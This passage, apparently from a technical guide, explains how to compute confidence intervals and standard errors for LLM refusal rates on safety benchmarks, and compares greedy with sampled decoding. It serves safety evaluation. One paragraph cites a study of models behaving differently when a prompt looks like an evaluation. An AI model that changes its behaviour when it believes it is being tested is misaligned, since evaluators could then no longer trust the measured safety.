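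These intervals are still needed under greedy decoding. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model output, uses greedy decoding and a random subset of 180 prompts. It reports Wilson intervals because another random seed would have given a different subset. For a rate of 100%, its interval runs from 97.9% to 100%.

### No failures at all

When a model refuses every prompt, the "rule of three" gives the highest plausible failure rate. If the model fails to refuse a share f of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 refusals in 100 prompts, the evaluator can put the failure rate below about 3%, and after 400 in 400, below about 0.75%. These limits are slightly tighter than the table's because the rule is one-sided, so the whole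 5% error allowance goes to the upper limit.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) builds on 1983 work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand to calculate what a safety test can show when it finds no harmful responses. An evaluator needs 299 prompts without a harmful response to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the 5% significance level. AdvBench, which has 520 prompts by Kaur's count, is large enough for this.

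The simple standard error is much too small for rarer failures. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by only 23%, because a model with either rate would probably pass. A perfect score on a few hundred prompts is therefore decent evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against failures that occur once in several thousand requests.

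The relevant sample can also be smaller than the benchmark. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports the share of *answered* prompts that get an unsafe answer, and computes the Wilson interval from those prompts alone. If a model refuses 360 of 400 prompts, only 40 answers remain to judge. Even if all 40 were unsafe, the interval would extend down to 91%.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

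The coverage of an interval method is the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the true rate. For a model that truly refuses 98% of prompts like those in a 100-prompt benchmark, the normal interval's coverage is about 87%. It misses the true rate when a sample has no failures, which happens 13% of the time, and in the rare samples with eight or more. The Wilson interval contains the true rate whenever there are four failures or fewer, and its coverage is 94.9%.

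Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage over a wide range of rates. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in total, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell well short, even with 10,000 redraws per dataset. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

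The 92.5% is an average over all rates, including those near 50%, where the normal interval works well. For models that refuse 98% of the prompts, the figure is probably closer to the 87% above.

The main simulation favours the Beta interval because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Beta intervals became too wide on small datasets, but their coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal interval. The simulation doesn't favour the Wilson interval in this way, because that interval needs no prior.

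Anglin reached similar conclusions in simulations with 10 to 250 observations and true rates from 50% to 95%. The normal interval and the ordinary percentile bootstrap were the least accurate methods. To improve the bootstrap, Anglin proposes adding one or two artificial successes and as many failures to the data before redrawing. This is useful for ratios and other statistics that have no Wilson formula. For 100 refusals in 100 prompts, adding one of each gives an interval from about 97% to 100%, and adding two of each widens it to 95% to 100%.

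Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals as standard practice. Miller recommends the normal interval, arguing that the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with finite variance and a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000, so their disagreement is about the small benchmarks that people actually use. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size at which the normal interval becomes safe, because it depends on the context.

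The normal interval for a refusal rate is reliable only when enough prompts receive the rarer verdict, and two is too few at any benchmark size. A model that refuses 98% of 100 prompts and one that refuses 99.8% of 1,000 prompts each fail to refuse about two. The normal interval does equally badly in both cases, and in the larger one it covers the true rate only about 86% of the time. The running case has 40 non-refusals, so the normal interval is safe there. Since the Wilson interval takes one line of code and matches the normal interval on large samples, there is little reason to use the normal interval for a single refusal rate.

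### Prompts that come in groups

All the intervals so far assume that the prompts are independent. But a list of 400 prompts may contain only 40 ideas, each written ten ways by paraphrasing, translating or filling in a template. A model that refuses one version of a request for a phishing email will probably refuse the other nine.

Let v = r(1 − r) be the variance of one verdict, and let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts in the same group. The number of refusals in a group of m prompts has a variance made up of m single variances, each v, and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρv. The total is

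mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent prompts would give mv. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and the standard error is multiplied by its square root. With 400 prompts in 40 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the standard error rises from 1.5 points to 1.5 × √2.8 = 2.5 points. The 400 prompts give about the same precision as 143 independent ones.

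The next table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for a 90% refusal rate on 400 prompts.

| Prompts per group | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 9.5 |

When groups are large, even a weak correlation within them increases the standard error substantially. Ten groups of 40 prompts at ρ = 0.05 have about the same standard error as 40 groups of ten at ρ = 0.2.

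An evaluator with the verdicts in hand doesn't need to estimate ρ separately. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that adds the products of deviations within each group to the ordinary variance. It simplifies to

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ (R − mr)²),

where the sum runs over the groups, R is the number of refusals in a group, m is the number of prompts in it, and r is the overall refusal rate.

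The model in the running example might refuse all ten prompts in 20 of the groups, nine in 15 groups, and five in the remaining five, for a total of 200 + 135 + 25 = 360 refusals. At an overall rate of 90%, the expected number per group is nine, so the deviations are +1, 0 and −4. The squared deviations sum to 20 × 1 + 15 × 0 + 5 × 16 = 100, and the clustered standard error is √100/400, or 2.5 points. Most of this error comes from the five groups in which the model refuses only half the prompts.

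Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10. By the design effect formula, the MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question.

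None of these benchmarks measures refusals, and the correlation between refusals of related prompts could be higher or lower. Some paraphrases do change whether a model refuses. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduces ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of close paraphrases, built to find cases where a model answers one wording and refuses another. A correlation estimated from ParaGuard would probably be too low for an ordinary benchmark, because ParaGuard's designers kept only prompts that automatic safety filters classed as ambiguous. A model is more likely to respond the same way to ten versions of a plainly harmful request.

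### Repeated answers are a group too

Several answers to one prompt also form a group. If greedy decoding gives the same answer on every run, ρ = 1 and the design effect equals the number of runs. Answers can differ under random sampling, but they still form a group because they share a prompt.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026) compares how chatbots respond to a single written scenario in different deployment settings, with 30 runs per setting. When a behaviour appears in all 30 runs, the Wilson interval is 88.6% to 100%. The paper states that its intervals describe variation between runs and can't support conclusions about other scenarios, for which the sample size is one.

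Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on biological research prompts in *RefusalBench*. As a check, they also wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and ran each five times at a temperature of 0.7. Seven models refused in all 75 trials, and the published Wilson interval for each is 95.1% to 100%. That interval treats the 75 trials as independent. If the five trials of a prompt always agree, there are only 15 independent observations, and the Wilson interval for new prompts of the same kind starts at 79.6%. The right lower bound is somewhere between 79.6% and 95.1%, but we can't narrow it down using these seven models, because we can't estimate the correlation between trials when the verdicts never vary.

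### Redrawing whole groups

To handle groups in the bootstrap, the evaluator draws 40 groups with replacement instead of 400 single prompts, keeps all ten prompts of each group drawn, and recomputes the rate. In the example above, this gives the same 2.5 points as the formula.

*Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models as defenders against AI-written scams, uses this method on 20 families of scenarios, keeping all the variants of each selected family in every redraw. It uses the same draws for every model, so models are compared on the same families. The paper notes that the intervals describe variation across the families it constructed and don't guarantee anything about real deployments.

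Both the formula and the group bootstrap become unreliable with few groups. Anglin found that an accurate interval must use the effective number of observations and replace the usual 1.96 with a multiplier from a t-distribution with the right degrees of freedom. That multiplier is 2.02 with 40 groups and 2.78 with five. In Anglin's simulations, a bootstrap that redrew groups and then the items inside them was more accurate than one that redrew only groups when each group had a moderate number of items, but it gave intervals that were too wide when each had only a few.

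Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions and found that clustered standard errors still gave poor coverage on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every size they tried.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how this can affect a published result. It tests whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like part of an evaluation, using 20 items with 84 responses each and a bootstrap that redraws whole items. For an effect on refusals, the standard test and the bootstrap gave similar p-values, 0.050 and 0.062. For an effect on harmful answers, the standard test gave 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18. The paper attributes the higher value to redraws that contained almost no harmful answers, which made the estimated standard errors unstable, and it keeps 0.025 as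 its main result. The effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the redraws, which gives that choice some support. But the standard test also relies on large-sample theory, so neither p-value is very reliable with only 20 items and rare events.

### Which groups count

The same data can contain several kinds of groups. RefusalBench has 141 prompts in 47 bundles. The three prompts in a bundle set the same task but name targets with different levels of biological risk. Each of the 19 models answered every prompt five times, so two responses may share a bundle, a prompt or a model.

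Weidener and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's models and other companies' models refuse, using a regression on 12,684 responses from 18 models that adjusted for task type and risk level. The odds of refusal (refusals per non-refusal) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. The researchers attribute this difference to the whole service through which users reach the models, including any filters, and not necessarily to the models themselves.

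The estimate of this ratio was 21.03 whether they grouped the responses by prompt or by model. The 95% interval ran from 14.58 to 30.34 when they grouped by prompt, and from 5.70 to 77.55 when they grouped by model. The second interval is 3.6 times as wide on the regression's logarithmic scale.

The simple standard error is too small for a general claim about companies because all the responses from one model come from the same company. More prompts would reveal more about these 18 models but would not add any models to the comparison, and only four of the 18 are Anthropic's. A further analysis also found more variance between models (2.70) than between prompts (0.85). Weidener and colleagues favor the wider interval, which is the right one for a general claim about companies. The narrower interval shows how much the ratio for these particular models would change with new prompts.

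For one model's refusal rate, an evaluator can resample individual prompts or larger groups of prompts. The evaluator should resample the largest unit that a new version of the benchmark would replace as a whole. If a new version would have new templates, each with its own ten fillings, the evaluator should resample templates.

### Fixed categories and sampled groups

Harm categories often shouldn't be resampled as whole groups, even though a model may refuse nearly all prompts about weapons and only half of those about financial advice. Miller's clustered formula assumes that the groups are independent draws. This is reasonable for passages in a reading test, which could easily have been different ones, but not for a benchmark designed to cover a fixed list of categories, such as the 44 in SORRY-Bench. A second version of that benchmark would have the same 44 categories with new prompts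 in each, so no resample should include fraud three times and leave out harassment.

The evaluator should therefore redraw prompts separately within each category, as with the plain and disguised requests earlier. The example with 40 groups shows how much this matters. All three rows below use the same verdicts.

| What the 40 groups are | What the bootstrap redraws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
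| Irrelevant to the verdicts | Single prompts from the whole list | 1.5 points |
| A fixed list of categories | Prompts within each group | 1.3 points |
| A sample of possible topics or templates | Whole groups | 2.5 points |

Differences between groups reduce the standard error if the groups are fixed, but increase it if the groups are sampled. An evaluator who wrongly treats sampled templates as fixed categories would report about half the correct standard error.

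Whether to treat the categories as fixed or as a sample also depends on the claim. The standard error of 1.3 points would be right for a claim about refusals across the 40 listed categories. For a claim about harmful requests in general, including kinds not on the list, the categories are a sample, and 2.5 points would be the better guide. Using that figure still requires assuming that the listed categories resemble a random selection, which is doubtful because authors usually list the most obvious harms first.

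Many benchmarks need both methods because they have sampled groups inside fixed categories. RefusalBench divides its 47 bundles among eight types of protein-design task, with a set number of bundles for each. A suitable bootstrap for one model's refusal rate would redraw bundles within each task type, keeping the number of bundles per type fixed and the three prompts in each bundle together. The stability optimisation type has only three bundles. If a model treats all three alike, the redraws will show no variation within that type, even though the model might treat a fourth bundle differently. Weidener and colleagues label their results for this task type exploratory.

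## What does greedy decoding remove from the variance, and what does it leave?

A refusal rate can change because the evaluator uses different prompts, or because the model answers the same prompts differently. Greedy decoding should remove the second kind of change. But with one answer per prompt, the standard error for the generalised rate depends only on the rate and the number of prompts at any temperature, so it is no smaller for a greedy rate than for an equal sampled rate on the same number of prompts.

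### Two parts of the variance

Let p again be the chance that the model refuses a given prompt, now at a particular temperature, and let R be the generalised rate at that temperature. The evaluator collects one answer per prompt.

The between-prompt variance measures how much p varies across prompts. It is the average of (p − R)², which equals the average of p² minus R².

The within-prompt variance measures how much the verdict varies when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. For a single prompt it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model refuses. Its average over all prompts is the average refusal rate R minus the average of p².

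The average of p² appears in both parts with opposite signs, so it cancels when we add them:

between-prompt + within-prompt = [avg(p²) − R²] + [R − avg(p²)] = R(1 − R).

Miller uses the law of total variance to split the variance of evaluation scores in the same way. With n independent prompts and one independent answer to each, the variance of the observed rate is R(1 − R)/n, so temperature can affect the variance only by changing R. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

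For example, one model might always refuse 90% of prompts and never refuse the rest, while another refuses every prompt with a probability of 0.9. The variance is entirely between prompts for the first model and entirely within prompts for the second. In a single run on 400 fresh prompts, both refusal rates have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the evaluator could not tell from the verdicts which model was which.

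Under ideal greedy decoding, each prompt's refusal probability p is 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is always zero and the within-prompt variance disappears. Because p² now equals p, the between-prompt variance grows to R(1 − R), which is the total variance.

### An example with three kinds of prompt

Suppose that, at the temperature its users get, a model treats the population of prompts as follows.

| Share of prompts | Chance of refusal, p | p(1 − p) | Greedy verdict |
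|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 0 | Refusal |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | Refusal |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.21 | No refusal |

Suppose that, under sampling, a model always refuses 70% of prompts, refuses another 20% with probability 0.8, and refuses the remaining 10% with probability 0.3. The sampled refusal rate is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 89%, so the total variance of one verdict is 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.0979. Of this, 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.053 is within prompts and the other 0.0449 is between prompts. If greedy decoding always produces the more likely verdict, the greedy refusal rate is 90% and the total variance is 0.09, all of it between prompts.

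The next table gives the standard errors for 400 prompts. The last column shows how much the rate would vary if the evaluator reran the model on the same 400 prompts.

| Method | Expected rate | Between-prompt variance | Remaining within-prompt variance | Standard error over new prompts | Variation on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer each | 89% | 0.0449 | 0.0530 | 1.56 points | 1.15 points |
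| Average of ten sampled answers | 89% | 0.0449 | 0.0053 | 1.12 points | 0.36 points |
| One greedy answer each | 90% | 0.0900 | 0 | 1.50 points | 0 |

Greedy decoding eliminates the variation between runs on the same prompts but hardly changes the standard error over new prompts. The standard error fell from 1.56 to 1.50 points only because the refusal rate moved from 89% to 90%, further from 50%. It could also have risen. If 10% of prompts had a refusal chance of 0.8, 20% had a chance of 0.3, and the rest were always refused, the sampled rate would be 84% and the greedy rate 80%, and greedy decoding would raise the standard error from 1.83 to 2.00 points.

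If the 400 prompts are the whole pool, the last column is also the standard error of the benchmark rate, so greedy decoding does help in that case. But it also changes what the benchmark rate means, from the average probability of refusal under sampling to the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding.

### When greedy decoding doesn't pick the likelier verdict

Rounding each p to the more likely verdict matches greedy decoding exactly only if a single token decides the verdict, with one possible token for refusing and one for complying. Suppose a response can open with "Sorry" (40%), "Sure" (35%) or "Here" (25%), and only "Sorry" leads to a refusal. Sampling produces a refusal 40% of the time, which rounds to compliance, but greedy decoding always picks "Sorry" and so always produces a refusal. In a longer response, the model can also switch between complying and refusing after the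 opening. The chance of refusal is then a sum over very many possible responses, while greedy decoding follows only one of them.

Refusals come closer to the single-token case than most behaviour does. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that checks whether a model would refuse under greedy decoding before it samples an answer. Of the 91 harmful JailbreakBench prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 87 got responses that began with the same few words, an apology followed by "but I". A few tokens are therefore usually enough to recognise a refusal. This makes rounding a reasonable approximation, but the evaluator still has to measure the greedy rate, because the chances of refusal under sampling don't determine it.

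The formula R(1 − R)/n, where R is the greedy refusal rate, holds for any pattern of 0s and 1s that greedy decoding produces, so it doesn't depend on the approximation.

### Miller's case against lowering the temperature

Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce variance. He imagines true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token, where the chance of a correct answer is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of 1, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the average within-question variance is 1/6. At a temperature of 0, the model always answers a question correctly if that chance was above one half, and always incorrectly otherwise. This eliminates the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance to 1/4.

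The tripling matters only to an evaluator who would otherwise have reduced the within-question variance by other means. With one sampled answer per question, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, the same as under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't increase the standard error for an evaluator who can collect only one answer per question, but it does mean that collecting more answers per question no longer reduces that error.

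Greedy decoding can also change the average score, as Miller's second example shows. If the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly across questions from 1/3 to 1, the average score is 67% at a temperature of 1 but 75% under greedy decoding (a temperature of 0). With 400 questions and one answer each, greedy decoding would lower the standard error slightly, from 2.4 to 2.2 percentage points. But if the evaluator wants the score at a temperature of 1, the greedy estimate is about eight points too high, and adding questions will not correct this.

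Greedy decoding still has advantages. It needs only one answer per prompt, and anyone with the same model and software can nearly reproduce the verdicts. It is also the right setting for a system that runs greedily in deployment. And it helps a developer see which of 400 old prompts a new version handles differently, because it avoids changes caused by sampling. In the example above, one sampled run would be expected to disagree with the greedy run on 28 verdicts.

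Xie and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for SORRY-Bench because commercial chat services sample their answers by default and several earlier benchmarks used that value. They note that the MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark used 0.01 to reduce variability, though its developers acknowledged that models may give more unsafe responses at higher temperatures. TrustLLM used 1 for its generation tasks.

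The temperature should match that of the system the refusal rate is meant to describe. If users receive sampled answers, a greedy rate isn't a better estimate of what they see just because it is repeatable.

### Averaging several answers

An evaluator who samples K answers to each prompt and averages their verdicts divides the within-prompt part by K:

variance of the rate = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance/K)/n.

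In the running example, the standard error falls quickly at first and then levels off.

| Answers per prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error with 400 prompts (points) | 1.56 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

In Miller's uniform example, sampling K answers per question multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers therefore reduce it by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, and the reduction approaches two thirds as K grows. For questions with a one-token answer, he suggests reading the probability of the correct token directly from the model, which removes the within-question part of the variance in a single pass. This rarely works for refusals, because the judge needs a whole response.

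Adding new prompts reduces the standard error much more than collecting more answers to the same prompts. Ten answers to each of 400 prompts require 4,000 responses and give a standard error of 1.12 points, about the same as one answer to each of 780 prompts. One answer to each of 4,000 prompts would give a standard error of 0.49 points. Repeated answers are mainly useful when the evaluator has run out of prompts and can't easily write more.

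Two answers per prompt are enough to estimate how much repetition could help. The chance that two independent answers to one prompt get different verdicts is 2p(1 − p), so half the share of prompts where the verdicts differ estimates the within-prompt variance. In the example, the verdicts would differ on 10.6% of prompts, which gives 0.053. An evaluator could do this on a small pilot set before doing more runs.

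To calculate the standard error, the evaluator should average the verdicts for each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of these 400 averages by √400. Pooling all 4,000 verdicts would give 0.49 points, less than half the correct figure.

### Bootstrapping several answers

The equivalent bootstrap redraws prompts with replacement and keeps all K answers to each prompt together, as with any other group. The job-search company Indeed compared this method with four alternatives on its engineering blog in July 2026. It simulated a model that chooses among four labels and is right 70% of the time, generating 2,000 datasets per setting and redrawing each 5,000 times. The results below are for 200 inputs and a nominal coverage of 95%.

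| Method | Answers per input | Coverage | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw inputs, one answer each | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Redraw inputs, keep all answers | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Redraw inputs, then redraw answers within each | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Redraw inputs, pick one of the answers each time | 5 | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Take the most common answer, then redraw inputs | 5 | 0% | 8.9 points |

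Redrawing answers within each input makes the interval too wide because it counts most of the within-input variance a second time. Picking one answer per redraw also makes the interval too wide, because it gives the uncertainty of a single-answer evaluation when the estimate averages five answers.

The last method, majority voting, fails because it estimates a different quantity. If a model is right 70% of the time on every question, the majority of three independent answers is right 78% of the time. Similarly, in the example with 400 prompts, the majority of three sampled verdicts is a refusal for 90.1% of prompts, compared with 89% for a single answer. Like greedy decoding, majority voting pushes each prompt's chance of refusal towards 0 or 1. It suits a system that takes a vote before replying, but not one that sends users a single sampled answer.

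Indeed suggests starting with three or five answers per input. Its simulation makes repetition look unusually valuable because only 2.5% of the variance was between inputs. The share of variance between inputs equals the correlation ρ between two answers to the same input, and adding answers can't reduce the standard error below √ρ times its single-answer value. That floor is 16% in Indeed's simulation. In the three-group example, ρ is 0.46 and the floor is 68%, so even unlimited answers per input would remove less than a third of the standard error.

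### Answers that depend on the same random numbers

The formulas above assume that the model's answers to different prompts are independent once the prompts are fixed. Results from Howard and colleagues suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong. They measured how often a model's sampled response keeps the refusal it would give under greedy decoding, repeating each measurement with ten random seeds. On 967 WildJailbreak prompts that Gemma-4-E4B refused under greedy decoding, 86.3% of sampled responses at a temperature of 2.0 were still refusals. This share had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across the ten runs, whereas the expected value with independent answers is at most √(0.863 × 0.137/967), or 1.1 points.

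One possible explanation is that every prompt in a run used the same seed. The software uses random numbers to choose tokens, so if every response starts with the same random numbers, an unusual draw that changes one response's normal opening may change many others too. Howard and colleagues don't investigate the cause, and the effect isn't universal. Gemma-4-E2B's standard deviation on the same benchmark was 0.64 points, below the limit of 0.81 that independence implies.

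A bootstrap of one run can't detect this problem, because redrawing the prompts doesn't change the random numbers behind their answers. An evaluator who samples answers should give each prompt its own seed and check the spread across complete runs. Greedy decoding avoids the problem because it uses no random numbers.

### Average rates at different temperatures

Experiments can show whether greedy decoding biases the refusal rate of real models. Xie and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, once at temperature 0.7 and once with greedy decoding. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model fulfilled.

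| Model | Temperature 0.7 | Greedy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 36% | +1 |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 21% | +3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 32% | 37% | +5 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 65% | −2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 65% | −3 |

They conclude that greedy decoding has no significant effect. That is fair for most of the models, but the five-point change for Vicuna is harder to dismiss. On fixed prompts, the rerun variation of a 32% rate is at most 2.2 points if the answers are independent. Elsewhere the paper gives Vicuna's ordinary rate as 35%, which would reduce the change to two points. Xie and colleagues also ran 26 open-weight models three times each at temperature 0.7 and describe the effect of random sampling on the overall rates as generally negligible.

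Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave models the same safety prompts many times. In a calibration study of Gemma 3N E4B, the share of failed responses rose from 5.5% at a temperature of 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The main study tested four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Broadwater computed intervals by bootstrapping over prompts, using the same resampled prompts at every temperature. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B changed little across temperatures relative to the width of those intervals.

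The exception was GPT-OSS 20B, whose failure rate fell from about 8% at a temperature of 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of the drop must have come from the model producing less gibberish, which Broadwater counts as a failure, rather than from better refusals. At a temperature of 0, 6.1% of its responses were gibberish, and only 1.7% were harmful answers or other non-refusals.

Comparing the two studies is more relevant to the choice of prompts. At a temperature of 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed 5.5% of the time on the calibration prompts and 19.5% on the main set, although both sets came from the same taxonomy of risks. The comparison is loose, since Broadwater designed the first study only to choose settings for the second. Still, the failure rate was 14 points higher on the main set, while raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 on the calibration prompts added about two points.

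In newer work, Howard and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, sampling ten responses per prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. At 1.0, Llama-3.1-8B kept between 98.5% and 99.7% of its greedy refusals, depending on the dataset, and Qwen2.5-7B kept between 94.2% and 96.8%. At 2.0, far above the usual settings, the seven models kept 91.9% on average, and the lowest figure was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak.

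These figures count only the refusals that sampling loses, not the new refusals it produces on prompts that the model would answer under greedy decoding, so the net change in the refusal rate could be smaller. For Llama at a temperature of 1.0, Howard and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with their own method, which restores the greedy refusals. The share of prompts that the model handled as the dataset intended differed by at most 0.15 points. The refusal rate could still have changed by more than that, because a lost refusal counts as an error on a harmful prompt and as an improvement on a harmless one, and the two can cancel out.

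The experiments show that at temperatures up to about 1, the average usually moves by no more than a few points. That is comparable to the standard error of a benchmark with a few hundred prompts, so it can matter for close comparisons. The direction varies by model, so no standard correction would work for all of them.

### Changes on single prompts

Switching from sampling to greedy decoding can change the chance of refusal on many prompts while barely changing the overall refusal rate. In the example with 400 prompts, the switch raises the chance of refusal from 0.8 to 1 on 80 prompts and lowers it from 0.3 to 0 on 40. The first group adds 16 expected refusals and the second removes 12, so the total rises by four, or one percentage point.

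*The Instability of Safety* measures this movement directly. It uses 876 harmful prompts (491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench) and four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the five labels were not all the same.

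| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 |

The average was 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8% at a temperature of 0, where ideal greedy decoding would give zero. But compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1.0. The paper suggests that some responses at that setting may be too incoherent to help with the request.

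The share of prompts with a verdict flip grows with the number of answers sampled per prompt. In the three-group example, five answers would disagree on 22% of the prompts and twenty would disagree on 30%, though the model is the same and its rate varies by only 1.15 points between runs. The share also depends on how partial compliance is scored. Over all 20 runs per prompt, 24.9% of prompts had at least one change of label on average. That figure falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

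The results for Llama at a temperature of 1.0 also give a rough upper limit on the within-prompt variance. A prompt whose five verdicts split four to one has an estimated variance of 0.2, and one whose verdicts split three to two has 0.3. Given how many prompts had mixed verdicts and how strongly the verdicts agreed on average, the within-prompt variance is at most about 0.06. The model's refusal rate over all temperatures was 79.3%, which implies a total variance of about 0.16. Most of the variance is therefore between prompts, and averaging an unlimited number of answers per prompt would reduce the standard error by at most a fifth.

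A minority of prompts accounts for most of the instability. In a separate analysis of Llama, with a different judge, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts got the same label in fewer than 16 of 20 runs, while all 15 self-harm prompts reached that threshold. A benchmark with many borderline requests will therefore have more within-prompt variance than one of plainly dangerous requests.

Howard and colleagues' figures show the same concentration. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama failed to refuse about 1.3% of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding in any one run. If every one of those refusals had been equally likely to change, about 12% of the prompts would have produced at least one non-refusal in ten runs. The actual figure was 3.2%, so the non-refusals came repeatedly from the same few prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, 17.2% of the prompts produced at least one non-refusal in ten runs.

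For some safety questions, these prompts matter more than the average because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. In *The Instability of Safety*, among prompts that ever produced a compliant answer, the median expected number of attempts before the first one was two. Broadwater found fewer prompts with a perfect record under repeated testing than in a conventional test with three answers each. A prompt that fails 2% of the time will probably pass three attempts but fail at least once in a hundred. Its average failure rate is 2% in both tests, so evaluators worried about persistent users should report both the refusal rate and the chance of at least one failure in a stated number of attempts.

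## Does a greedy refusal rate stay the same when the evaluation is rerun?

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but a rerun on the same prompts can still produce different text and, less often, different verdicts. In tests on refusals, between almost none and about 6% of verdicts differ between two runs. Flips toward refusal and flips toward compliance partly cancel, so the refusal rate on a few hundred prompts usually changes by about one percentage point or less.

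### How rounding changes an answer

Computers round the numbers they store, and language models usually run in 16-bit formats that round heavily. In one of these, bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. The total therefore depends on the order of addition. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total for these three numbers.

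A graphics processor (GPU) scores the possible next tokens by adding up very long lists of numbers, splitting the work into parts. The software chooses the split based on the shape of the calculation, which depends on how many prompts the model processes together (the batch size). The type and number of GPUs also affect the order of addition. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores on different occasions.

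These differences matter when two tokens nearly tie. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration. Under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" under the first configuration and "have" under the second. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers diverged from that word on.

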